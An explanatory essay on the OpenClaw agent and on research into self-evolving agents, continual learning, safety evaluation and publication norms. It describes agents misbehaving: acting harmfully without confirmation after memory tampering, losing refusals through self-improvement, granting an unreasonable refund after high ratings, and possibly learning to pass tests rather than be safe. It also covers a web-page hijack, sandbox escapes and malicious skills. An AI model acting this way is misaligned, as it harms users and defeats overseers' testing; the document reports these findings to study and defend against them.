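Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It has also been called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Steinberger built it for chores such as managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders, and it became popular after a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*.

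Willison (2026) noted that by 15 February, less than three months after the first code appeared, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub, a website for sharing code. By late August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, which are copies people make to change the code. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, it is the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure attention better than use, but Wang and colleagues cite a count of more than 220,000 installations. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI would give money and technical help to a new foundation for the project.

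The evidence on what users gained is mostly anecdotal. One maintainer told GitHub that OpenClaw's agents did his work while he played with his children. Another said that many successful first-time contributors were non-programmers who used an agent to write a change that solved a specific problem they had. A third described people who gave up sleep because they could do a week's work in a night. All three work on the project, and none measured the time saved.

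### What it stores between sessions

OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files on the user's computer. The table combines descriptions from OpenClaw's *Memory overview* and Wang and colleagues' study.

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The agent's personality and values | Start of every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Start of every session |
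| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of every session |
| Daily notes | Observations and summaries of conversations | Today's and yesterday's when a new conversation starts, older ones through search |

The agent also has a folder of skills, which are saved procedures for recurring tasks. A skill can include programs as well as written instructions.

OpenClaw moves facts into long-term memory in stages. The agent first writes them in its daily notes. Before the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long, it gives the agent an extra turn, invisible to the user, to save anything important. A scheduled process called dreaming later scores the notes, partly by how often the agent has looked them up and for how many different questions. It copies the highest-scoring notes into MEMORY.md and writes a diary of its changes for the user to read. Google's sleep method has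 a similar purpose but stores the result in the model's weights instead of in text.

Writing a rule in an agent's notes does not enforce it. If a user tells the agent never to send an email without asking, the agent can write that down, but only the software's permission settings can block an email the user hasn't approved.

### Security failures and repairs

OpenClaw can run commands, use passwords and read messages from strangers, so an ordinary software flaw can do a lot of damage. One of the first serious flaws let a malicious web page take control of a visitor's OpenClaw, switch off its safety controls and run commands on the computer. The project fixed the flaw in late January and the people who found it disclosed it on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, which reported no known widespread attacks.

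Many more reports followed. Steinberger counts 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw blog. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It published only 14 of the 109 that their senders had marked critical. The real flaws included ways to escape the sandbox, the closed-off area where an agent can run programs safely, and errors in checking who was giving the agent orders.

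In September the security company Trail of Bits finished an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical. The project has fixed all that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One lesson was that when a user withdraws a permission, tasks already running must lose it too.

Some problems are harder to patch. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that criminals had put harmful skills, including two that stole data from Macs, on ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. This resembles the malicious package that reached PyTorch users in 2022. Moderators have to remove such skills without blocking good ones, and in one month they handled about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. *ASTELD* (2026), a case study from August, found that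 OpenClaw kept passwords and access keys in plain text. Steinberger's post describes work to replace these secrets with references so that they stay out of prompts and logs.

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because its code was public. The number of flaws that outsiders found supports this. The project could also fix the code for everyone who installed updates, which DeepSeek could not do for R1's weights. However, huge numbers of people had installed OpenClaw before the project released most of the fixes, and nobody can make the owners of old installations or forks adopt those fixes.

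Steinberger also disputes some of the criticism. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access to their computers, which the paper later acknowledged. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, so the study mainly shows what can happen when people ignore that limit.

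### Tampering with memory

Lasting memory can prolong the effect of an attack. If someone gets harmful text into an agent's files, the agent will load it again in later sessions, even after the original message is gone.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a working OpenClaw installation with real email and payment accounts. They tried 12 kinds of harm, including leaks of private data and financial losses, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Averaged over four models from early 2026, the agent took the harmful action in 24.6% of cases when its files were clean and in 64% to 74% after tampering, depending on the kind of file. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10% to 44%.

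The researchers then instructed the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its notes. Harmful changes fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate updates, such as recording a contact's details, also fell from 100% to about 6%. The instruction mostly stopped the agent from learning and did little to help it tell good updates from bad ones.

Software can make part of that distinction without relying on the model's judgement. In May, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) proposed labelling new memories, quarantining them or letting them expire. OpenClaw's documentation now describes a similar system that records where a note came from and keeps untrusted notes out of long-term memory. The documentation gives no figures on how well this works.

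### The misevolution experiments

An agent can also become less safe when nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution, meaning that an agent's attempts to improve itself lead somewhere harmful that its developers did not intend. They describe an agent *θ* as having four parts that can change:

*θ* = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

After each task, an update rule *f* uses the record of what the agent did, *τ*, and the feedback it received, *r*, to produce the next version:

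*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

Designers choose *f* to maximize total performance over many tasks. That total usually leaves out safety, so an update that raises performance counts as an improvement even if it weakens refusals. Shao and colleagues tested each of the four parts.

Some agents retrain their own weights. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. In AgentGen, a model invents practice environments and planning tasks. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises on tasks related to its recent failures. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, even though the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. Absolute-Zero's safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. After training, SEAgent followed some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously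 avoided. The Absolute-Zero result is weaker evidence because some of its models were base models, which have had little safety training to lose.

SE-Agent, a programming agent, writes down strategies from past tasks and reads them before new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion weights, for three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code before the repairs and 54.4% afterwards. The share of these requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and it neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%.

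In another memory experiment, agents worked in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Their memories linked certain actions with good ratings, and many agents repeated those actions where they made no sense. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. Seven leading models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without memory. The researchers had written these memories by hand, so the figure does not measure how often agents would form such habits on their own. In a smaller test with 100 simulated conversations, a service agent did form such a habit on its own. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which its safety score fell sharply.

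**Tools.** An agent can write a small program for one task and save it for later. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for a harmless first task could be dangerous when reused for the second. On average, 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe. In about half of those, the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The study did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new program each time, so it does not show how much of the danger came from reuse.

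Agents can also adopt tools that other people have published. In one study, researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often still refused only 7.3% of the samples.

AFlow searches for the best workflow, or sequence of steps, for a group of cooperating agents. After it optimised a group for programming, the group refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%. The new workflow looked harmless, since it produced three answers and chose the best. But it often chose the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was also the most dangerous.

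The table shows what happened when the researchers tried simple remedies.

| Part and measure | Before | After self-improvement | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe answers, Absolute-Zero (7 billion weights) | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: refusals, SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful completions, SE-Agent | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe choices, average of seven models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
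| Tools: refusals of malicious code, Qwen3-235B | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: refusals, AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful completions, AFlow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Shao and colleagues gave the model a short round of safety training. Their other remedies were all changes to the prompt. They told agents that memories were "for reference only", asked them to check whether outside code was safe before adopting it, or added a reminder to consider safety to the prompt for choosing the best answer. Every remedy helped, but none restored safety to its earlier level in the cases where that level was known. Asking agents to check outside code helped most, probably because they had not been looking for danger at all. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning new tools for flaws automatically, but did not test this.

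### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Shao and colleagues' clearest result on memory came from one model, and longer prompts can make models less reliable regardless of the prompts' content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They tested seven models that collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as using websites, and ran a control that replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

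| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra text, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the increase. Taken alone, Claude's five-point rise could be due to chance. But in a related test with notes collected in advance, all seven models became less safe on all three sets of harmful tasks.

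Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the notes. An agent that has done only harmless work has recorded many ways to finish a task and no reasons to refuse one, so its notes make it more likely to act. Consistent with this, GPT-4o became less safe when it retrieved more notes at a time. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests.

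In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful procedures carry over through the skills that agents save. They tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, using OpenClaw and three other agents. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then did three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its saved skills. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. For example, an agent that had once set up a program to send private settings to an outside address might do so again when a user asked only for the standard set-up.

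These results show that harm can outlast the request that caused it, but they don't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because few users would give an agent nine malicious tasks out of 18. Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy that worked better than any of Shao and colleagues' prompts. Their program checks each skill when the agent saves it, deletes the unsafe steps, and tracks what happens when the agent reuses the skill. On OpenClaw, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also removed some useful steps, and a gentler version that kept more of them cut harm by 16 points.

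Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *MemEvoBench*, that correcting the memory worked better than warning the model, though not in every test. They gave models a mixture of sound and misleading memories. When Qwen3-235B answered questions on subjects such as health and money, the memories misled it 76.9% of the time. Safety instructions reduced this to 49.1%, and a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20.4%. On tasks such as handling email, the same tool cut the rate only from 77.1% to 69.5%. Simulated users who rewarded risky shortcuts made the problem worse over time.

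### Why checks made before release expire

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety testing relies on the weights staying frozen. A government institute that tests a model can describe what users will get because they will get the same model. If the model keeps learning after release, users get a series of changed versions, and the institute's report no longer describes the one they are using.

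The essay illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it. No one has reported this happening in a large commercial model, but SEAgent's lost refusals show that something similar can happen in a small model.

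Zhao and colleagues' agents with stored notes became less safe than the same models without notes, even though the models' weights never changed. This suggests that the Oxford essay's warning is too narrow, since it covers only changes in weights and treats stored notes as a separate matter. A test of the model alone can therefore go out of date when either the weights or the notes change.

Testing the agent together with its memory is difficult, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum. Testers could invent a memory as large as a real one, but they would struggle to imitate months of connected events. They could instead test the agent at intervals after release, but this would cost more. The Oxford essay adds that an agent that learns from everything may learn from the tests too and become better at passing them than at being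 safe.

Continual learning could also weaken the protection that comes from removing dangerous material from training data, which Bengio and colleagues rate as one of the stronger protections for open models. A model with fixed weights can read such material after release, but it can use only a limited amount at a time, whereas a model that keeps learning could absorb all of it. Its developer could filter what it learns, but someone could supply the material in small pieces that look harmless individually. This is also an inference rather than an observed result, though people already do something very similar when they retrain open models on material that the developers left out.

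The claims about goals are more speculative. During training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release an agent learns from whatever its work rewards. The LessWrong essay compares it to a person who bills by the hour and becomes less honest about time. An agent might also notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm, decide which matters more, and save that decision to apply in all its later work. The refund experiment is the closest evidence, but it shows only a change in behaviour, not whether any goal changed.

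If agents share a memory, one agent's conclusions can reach the others. Agents working on the same programming project already read a common file of instructions. The essay argues that values which include a wish to influence later systems are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent that holds them has a reason to write them down. The cases documented so far are indirect, such as chatbot personas that have persuaded users to post prompts that bring them back in other conversations.

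### Readable notes and changed weights

Notes and weights differ most in how easily someone can undo a mistake. If OpenClaw has saved something false, its user can open the file and delete the line. Nobody knows how to reliably remove the same error from a model's weights without disturbing the rest, and the Oxford essay compares the attempt to brain surgery.

The risk also depends on how far a system can change. The LessWrong essay calls a change bounded if the system cannot move arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and describes unbounded changes that nobody can read as the most dangerous. Boundedness and readability are both matters of degree. For example, OpenClaw limits how much of MEMORY.md it loads, which limits the influence of that file but not of a growing collection of skills.

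Limiting the size of a change does not always limit its effect. In Shao and colleagues' service experiment, one well-rated refund was enough to change how the agent treated later customers. Readable notes protect people only if someone reads them, and the unsafe steps that Mao and colleagues found were inside otherwise useful skills. Text is also easier to copy, so someone who wanted to duplicate a misbehaving agent would need only its files and access to a suitable model.

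Developers could keep some control over changes to a model's weights, for example by holding back each update until a monitoring program has approved the behaviour behind it. The Oxford essay suggests measuring how far a model has moved from its tested version and repeating the tests when that distance passes a limit. It also suggests logging what the model learns and keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from those that change. None of these ideas is fully developed, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance.

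Developers can use simpler protections now for agents that keep notes. Shao and colleagues advise them to log every change an agent makes to itself, keep earlier versions, and practise restoring the last one known to be safe. They also recommend having a person approve high-stakes actions, which would limit the damage from an unnoticed bad memory.

### What lasting memory could improve

Users want agents that learn because fixed ones repeat their mistakes. A model trained in January has no information about software released in March, and may repeat the same error in a company's code no matter how often someone corrects it. Saved skills do help. Of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations, 15 completed more harmless tasks when they could learn, though 17 did more harm on malicious ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey, warns developers not to treat evidence that an agent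 has become more capable as evidence that it is still safe.

Memory may also help with safety. A supervisor can read an agent's notes to see what it knows and what it has been doing, which a single conversation may not reveal. An honest agent with a good record of its past actions could explain them more accurately. A developer could also correct a fault at once, without waiting for the next model. The LessWrong essay presents these as possibilities and notes that a method that teaches skills well might not teach good behaviour equally well. EchoSafe, a system described in the October survey, provides a little experimental support. It uses a memory of earlier cases to adjust its safety decisions about images and text, but the survey does not treat it as proof that the approach would work for agents with written notes.

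According to the same essay, AI companies are fairly unlikely to sell agents whose weights can change without limit, particularly if readable notes prove good enough for most office work. The essay predicts that open-source developers will release such agents anyway once continual learning is common, and that this could push companies to follow if the unrestricted versions are much more capable. Much of what those developers would need is already public. Google's papers describe how to convert a Llama model so that parts of it keep learning, and anyone who runs the result on their own computer can leave out the logs, the limits and the repeated tests.

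## Safety researchers deciding whether to publish

Researchers who want to make learning agents safer also have to decide what to publish. Controlling a system usually requires understanding it better, and that understanding can also help others build a more capable one. Safety researchers were arguing about this long before continual learning became popular, and one organisation chose secrecy as early as 2018.

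### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its results private. It would release a result only if staff explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares calls this policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018).

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful machine at a goal. As part of the new work, it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and hoped the alternative would produce systems people could understand and direct.

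Soares compared such work to interval arithmetic and probability theory to explain why publishing it might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for every result. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not have helped anyone build more powerful software. Probability theory was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so itself. Soares thought a successful theory of safe optimisation might resemble either one, and that it could take years to find out which. He therefore favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

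This argument depends on how fast AI is advancing. If deep learning was already close to human-level AI in 2018, a new theory would have had little time to speed up progress, and publishing would have been less risky. MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if progress was fast.

The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Soares reports that they had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't worked out whether the ideas could help someone build dangerous AI. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only if they wanted to release it. They also saved time by not writing for outsiders. Soares thought outsiders were missing little, because practical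 researchers had no use for earlier MIRI theories such as logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, because fewer outsiders would have worked with it, and to raise money from donors who could not see its results. Other safety researchers would miss out on useful ideas and could not offer MIRI their criticism. He still predicted that research would go significantly faster overall, but the evidence was mostly the researchers' own impressions, including his.

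By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that this research was progressing too slowly and had begun looking for other approaches. It later made policy and public communication its priorities. The problems may have been too hard under any publication policy, so this doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But other researchers can't learn from failed attempts that stay private, as they can from the public ones in the NanoGPT speedrun.

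### The 2023 debate about interpretability

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to identify the calculations that lead to an output, hoping, for example, to detect when a model is deceiving people. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the arguments for and against publishing and collected other researchers' opinions.

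They thought publication was good unless it advanced capabilities more than safety. Publishing lets more people build on the work, draws newcomers into the field and exposes mistakes. They saw several ways publishing could also make models more capable. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it better, although they knew of no case of this happening. Developers could use interpretability tools to find out sooner whether a change to a model had worked. A finding could also inspire someone else's design, and they knew of two papers inspired this way.

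One was the December 2022 paper on H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos". It drew on Anthropic's discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. H3's designers used Anthropic's explanation to sketch how a small attention network recalls stored items, and proposed an architecture that largely replaces attention. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, computation grows with *n*² in attention and with *n* log *n* in H3, where *n* is the length of the text. By these formulas, going from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens multiplies computation by 1,024 with attention but by only 48 with H3. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3, and its designers also credited interpretability research.

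People dispute how much this mattered. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* itself expresses doubt that the two papers will bring advanced AI much closer. One commenter knew of no design inspired by interpretability that had improved the best models. The commenter added that few advances of any kind last, so each case is weak evidence, and that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. A later essay on a Stanford University website, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. The essay counts informal analyses as interpretability, while people in the 2023 debate mostly did not, so both assessments may be right.

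Hobbhahn and Chan suspected interpretability had done little harm only because it did not work very well yet. They expected better tools to help safety and capabilities about equally. Lucius, one of the researchers they consulted, thought safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who understood that much could probably also design far more capable models.

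Both sides cited the fact that many more people work on capabilities than on safety. Some argued that a new finding adds proportionally more to the smaller field, while others replied that most readers would use it to build stronger models. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that the number of users is not decisive, because developers who already have many ways to improve a model may gain little from one more, while safety researchers who have no workable method could gain a great deal from their first. This argument is persuasive for routine findings, but not for a rare one as important as the transformer. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that five minor publications without harmful effects are weak evidence of what a major one would do.

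Secrecy can also make the tools worse. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted a writer who drew a comparison with PyTorch, which improved through thousands of small contributions from its users. That writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could easily look inside their models.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended matching the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, put it on a public preprint server or submit it to a conference. Each step reaches more people, and a larger share of them will be interested mainly in capabilities. They considered fundamental insights the riskiest to publish, methods for detecting what a model represents less risky, and further examples of a known mechanism very safe. They made a partial exception for tests of deception,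 because models trained against every published test may learn to pass without becoming honest. They suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much caution this required. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, wanted a large, open field and thought newcomers worried far too much. He recommended asking whether a result would directly help someone improve capabilities, and ignoring indirect effects because nobody can predict them. Stephen Casper said that research too risky to publish is often not worth doing. Soares still favoured privacy, and wanted a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

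### The unilateralist's curse

Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior. Asking others helps even if they are no wiser, because it counters the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone.

Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good. Five groups have the finding, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the finding is published about 67% of the time. With ten groups, it is published about 89% of the time.

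If the five groups agree to follow a majority vote, at least three of them have to make the mistake, and the probability falls to about 6%. The vote would rarely block a beneficial finding. If each group again has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority publishes such a finding 94% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be too strict, because they would then publish it only 33% of the time.

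In reality the groups' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because safety researchers read the same forums and hear the same arguments. If the groups tend to make the same mistakes, adding more groups raises the risk less than in the example, but a vote corrects fewer mistakes. A vote also doesn't bind groups that refuse to take part. A community like the one Soares proposed could hold such votes, but Lucius noted in 2023 that researchers at different organisations had little infrastructure for sharing sensitive work in confidence.

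### Continual learning in 2026

Deciding whether to publish is harder for research on continual learning, because safety researchers are studying an ability that companies are eager to build. The LessWrong series that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends three kinds of safety work and acknowledges that each could speed up the development of continual learning. Clarifying which approaches are possible may help developers choose one, building a safer version can mean making a better learning system, and a test that reveals dangerous learning also gives developers a score to improve.

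The series gives two precedents. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This made language models safe and steerable enough to release to the public, but probably also sped up progress towards dangerous abilities. OpenAI's o1 then popularised written reasoning, which people can read and monitor, but this also made models better at difficult problems. Each technique might have been better than the alternatives, but it is hard to say whether the benefits were worth the acceleration.

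### A benchmark for learning from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of whether AI systems improve with experience. The test covers programming, radio signals, disease outbreaks, databases, poker and sales forecasts. In each subject, a system is given a series of related problems with a hidden pattern, which it can discover only by working on them.

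In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that remembers these quirks should soon need fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so the system also has to recognise which of its knowledge is out of date.

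A stronger model may do well on all 40 questions without learning anything. To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. If *r*₁ is its average score with experience, *r*₀ its score without and *r*ₘ the highest possible score, then:

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘ − *r*₀)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The table shows selected results, averaged over the six subjects.

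| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Keeps the full history in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
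| ACE, which maintains a written playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The result for ACE supports this, but Mem0 had nearly the same gain as the full history when both used GPT-5.4. Many systems formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Each series had only tens of problems, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that works for months.

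The benchmark's creators want it to speed up the field. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that earlier papers had all used different tests and researchers needed a common target to optimise. Within weeks, Anthropic used the benchmark to show that its new Fable model managed memory better than Opus or Sonnet. Asawa expected developers to fix many of the observed failures during 2026.

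The score does not depend on whether people can read what a system has learned. All the systems tested in June kept their experience as text, but the creators have invited others to submit methods that change a model's weights, which Asawa expects to learn better in the long run. The benchmark could speed up the kind of learning that is hardest to inspect and reverse. The LessWrong series suggests adding a benchmark for readability, but cautions that it might draw attention to small differences between methods and away from the important difference between text and weights.

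Asawa is more cautious about openness than the benchmark's open invitation might suggest. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) reject both the unrestricted release of powerful models and the concentration of knowledge in a few companies. They propose nonprofit research institutions that would work on the most advanced AI, train independent experts and share knowledge responsibly, with lasting support from governments, companies and philanthropists. They think open science doesn't require releasing a model's weights or a company's most valuable secrets. They compare this to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how an invention works.

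Their essay leaves open who would decide what these institutions may share. It focuses on access to advanced models and the knowledge behind them, so it offers little guidance on a public test that helps everyone build better learning systems. In the interview, Asawa defends public benchmarks as a way to replace vague claims about AI progress with measurements.

### Testing how behaviour develops

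*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests aimed more directly at safety. Because a learning system can change after its developer has tested it, the paper calls for evaluators to study the whole course of its behaviour, which it calls a trajectory. The proposal covers systems that learn only within a conversation, systems that save notes and systems that change their own weights.

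Evaluators would first run the system through many long series of simulated interactions. Some series would imitate ordinary users, some would imitate attackers, and in others the system would choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the system's learning and test what it can do and how it tends to behave, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Repeating this many times would show which changes in the system are likely and how easily an attacker could cause them.

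They would then use the records to train a second program, a predictive monitor, to forecast the system's later behavior from its current state and upcoming inputs. If the monitor predicted that refusals would decline over the next hundred conversations, for example, the developer could intervene beforehand. The monitor should also report how certain its forecasts are and warn when a system is becoming harder to predict.

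Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that might defeat this plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in long-range weather forecasts. If a difference between two agents doubles in every session, it becomes about a thousand times as large after ten. The other is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every test run could settle into a harmless pattern while some untested series of inputs leads to a dangerous one, and an attacker could search for such inputs. Testing can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out, however many runs are harmless.

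Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are for real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend studying today's agents first and using the results to design more predictable ones. Developers could, for instance, stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer track it. The researchers acknowledge that companies could ignore this advice, and they leave regulation to later work.

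Publishing these tests seems less risky than publishing a general score for learning ability, because a forecast that refusals will decline is of little use to someone who only wants a more capable agent. But a developer could use the simulated environments, which provide months of realistic work with feedback, to train a learning agent as well as to test one. Evaluators could publish their methods and findings but share the environments only with other evaluators.

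### The argument for differential development

The LessWrong series recommends steering developers towards agents that keep their memories in readable text, with people able to edit or reverse what they learn. This is an argument for differential development, and it has five premises:

1. Developers will build agents that learn well whether or not safety researchers help, because such agents would be more useful, especially in AI research.
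2. Some ways of building them are safer than others.
3. Developers have not yet settled on one way, and an early choice could last.
4. Safety researchers can influence that choice by improving the safer methods and publishing the results.
5. The benefit of a safer choice outweighs the harm of making the ability arrive sooner.

The first premise is well supported, because many groups published methods for continual learning in 2026 alone. The second is true at least of correcting mistakes, which is much easier in text than in weights. But readable memory is not safe in itself, because SE-Agent refused far fewer malicious requests after reading its own notes.

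The third argument rests mainly on a comparison with readable reasoning. Developers now use a model's written reasoning to find faults, so they would switch to a more efficient but unreadable kind only if it were much better. If they build tools around text memories, they could become similarly reluctant to switch to learning in the weights. The fourth argument is weaker because, if Asawa is right that changing the weights will eventually work much better, improvements to text memory may only postpone the switch.

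The fifth premise is the hardest to judge. Suppose that learning in the weights would cause 10 units of harm and readable learning 4, and that each is equally likely to prevail. If a published method raises the chance of readable learning from 50% to 60%, the expected harm falls from 7 units to 6.4. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 units, publishing is worthwhile only if it speeds up the field by less than six months. If the method raises the chance only to 52%, the limit falls to just over one month. Nobody can currently measure a real project's effect on the chance of readable learning, or on the speed of the field, accurately enough to know whether it is within the limit.

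Soares and Nanda agreed that such effects are hard to predict, but Soares concluded that researchers should wait and Nanda that they should ignore all but the direct effects. Waiting has the advantage of keeping the decision open, because publication cannot be undone. It is less attractive when AI is advancing quickly, because a safer design may be useless if it appears after developers have chosen another. By Soares's own reasoning, fast progress also reduces the danger of publishing abstract theory, which takes years to affect practice. It does not reduce the risk of publishing a memory system that already works, since developers can adopt that within months.

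According to the LessWrong series, researchers should explain, for each project, why it won't speed up capabilities overall or why the acceleration is worth it. This is fairly easy for a tool that lets users inspect and undo an agent's memories, because the tool adds control without necessarily making the agent learn faster. For a method that makes text memory work as well as changing the weights, researchers would need to show that developers are likely to use it instead of weight changes. If developers add it to agents that also change their weights, those agents will learn faster and be no easier to correct.

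## Hazardous tests and data released in part, and the rules that apply

A test of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon is most useful when many people can run it, but an attacker may also learn something from its questions. Groups that build such tests, or that find weaknesses in other people's defences, often publish part of the work and withhold the rest, though they are rarely required to withhold anything. Conferences ask authors to consider harm but rarely reject papers because of it, and current law in the United States and the European Union does not restrict most published research.

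### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. AI companies already tested their models for dangerous knowledge, but their tests were private and covered only a few kinds of attack, so academics had no shared way to measure whether a safeguard worked.

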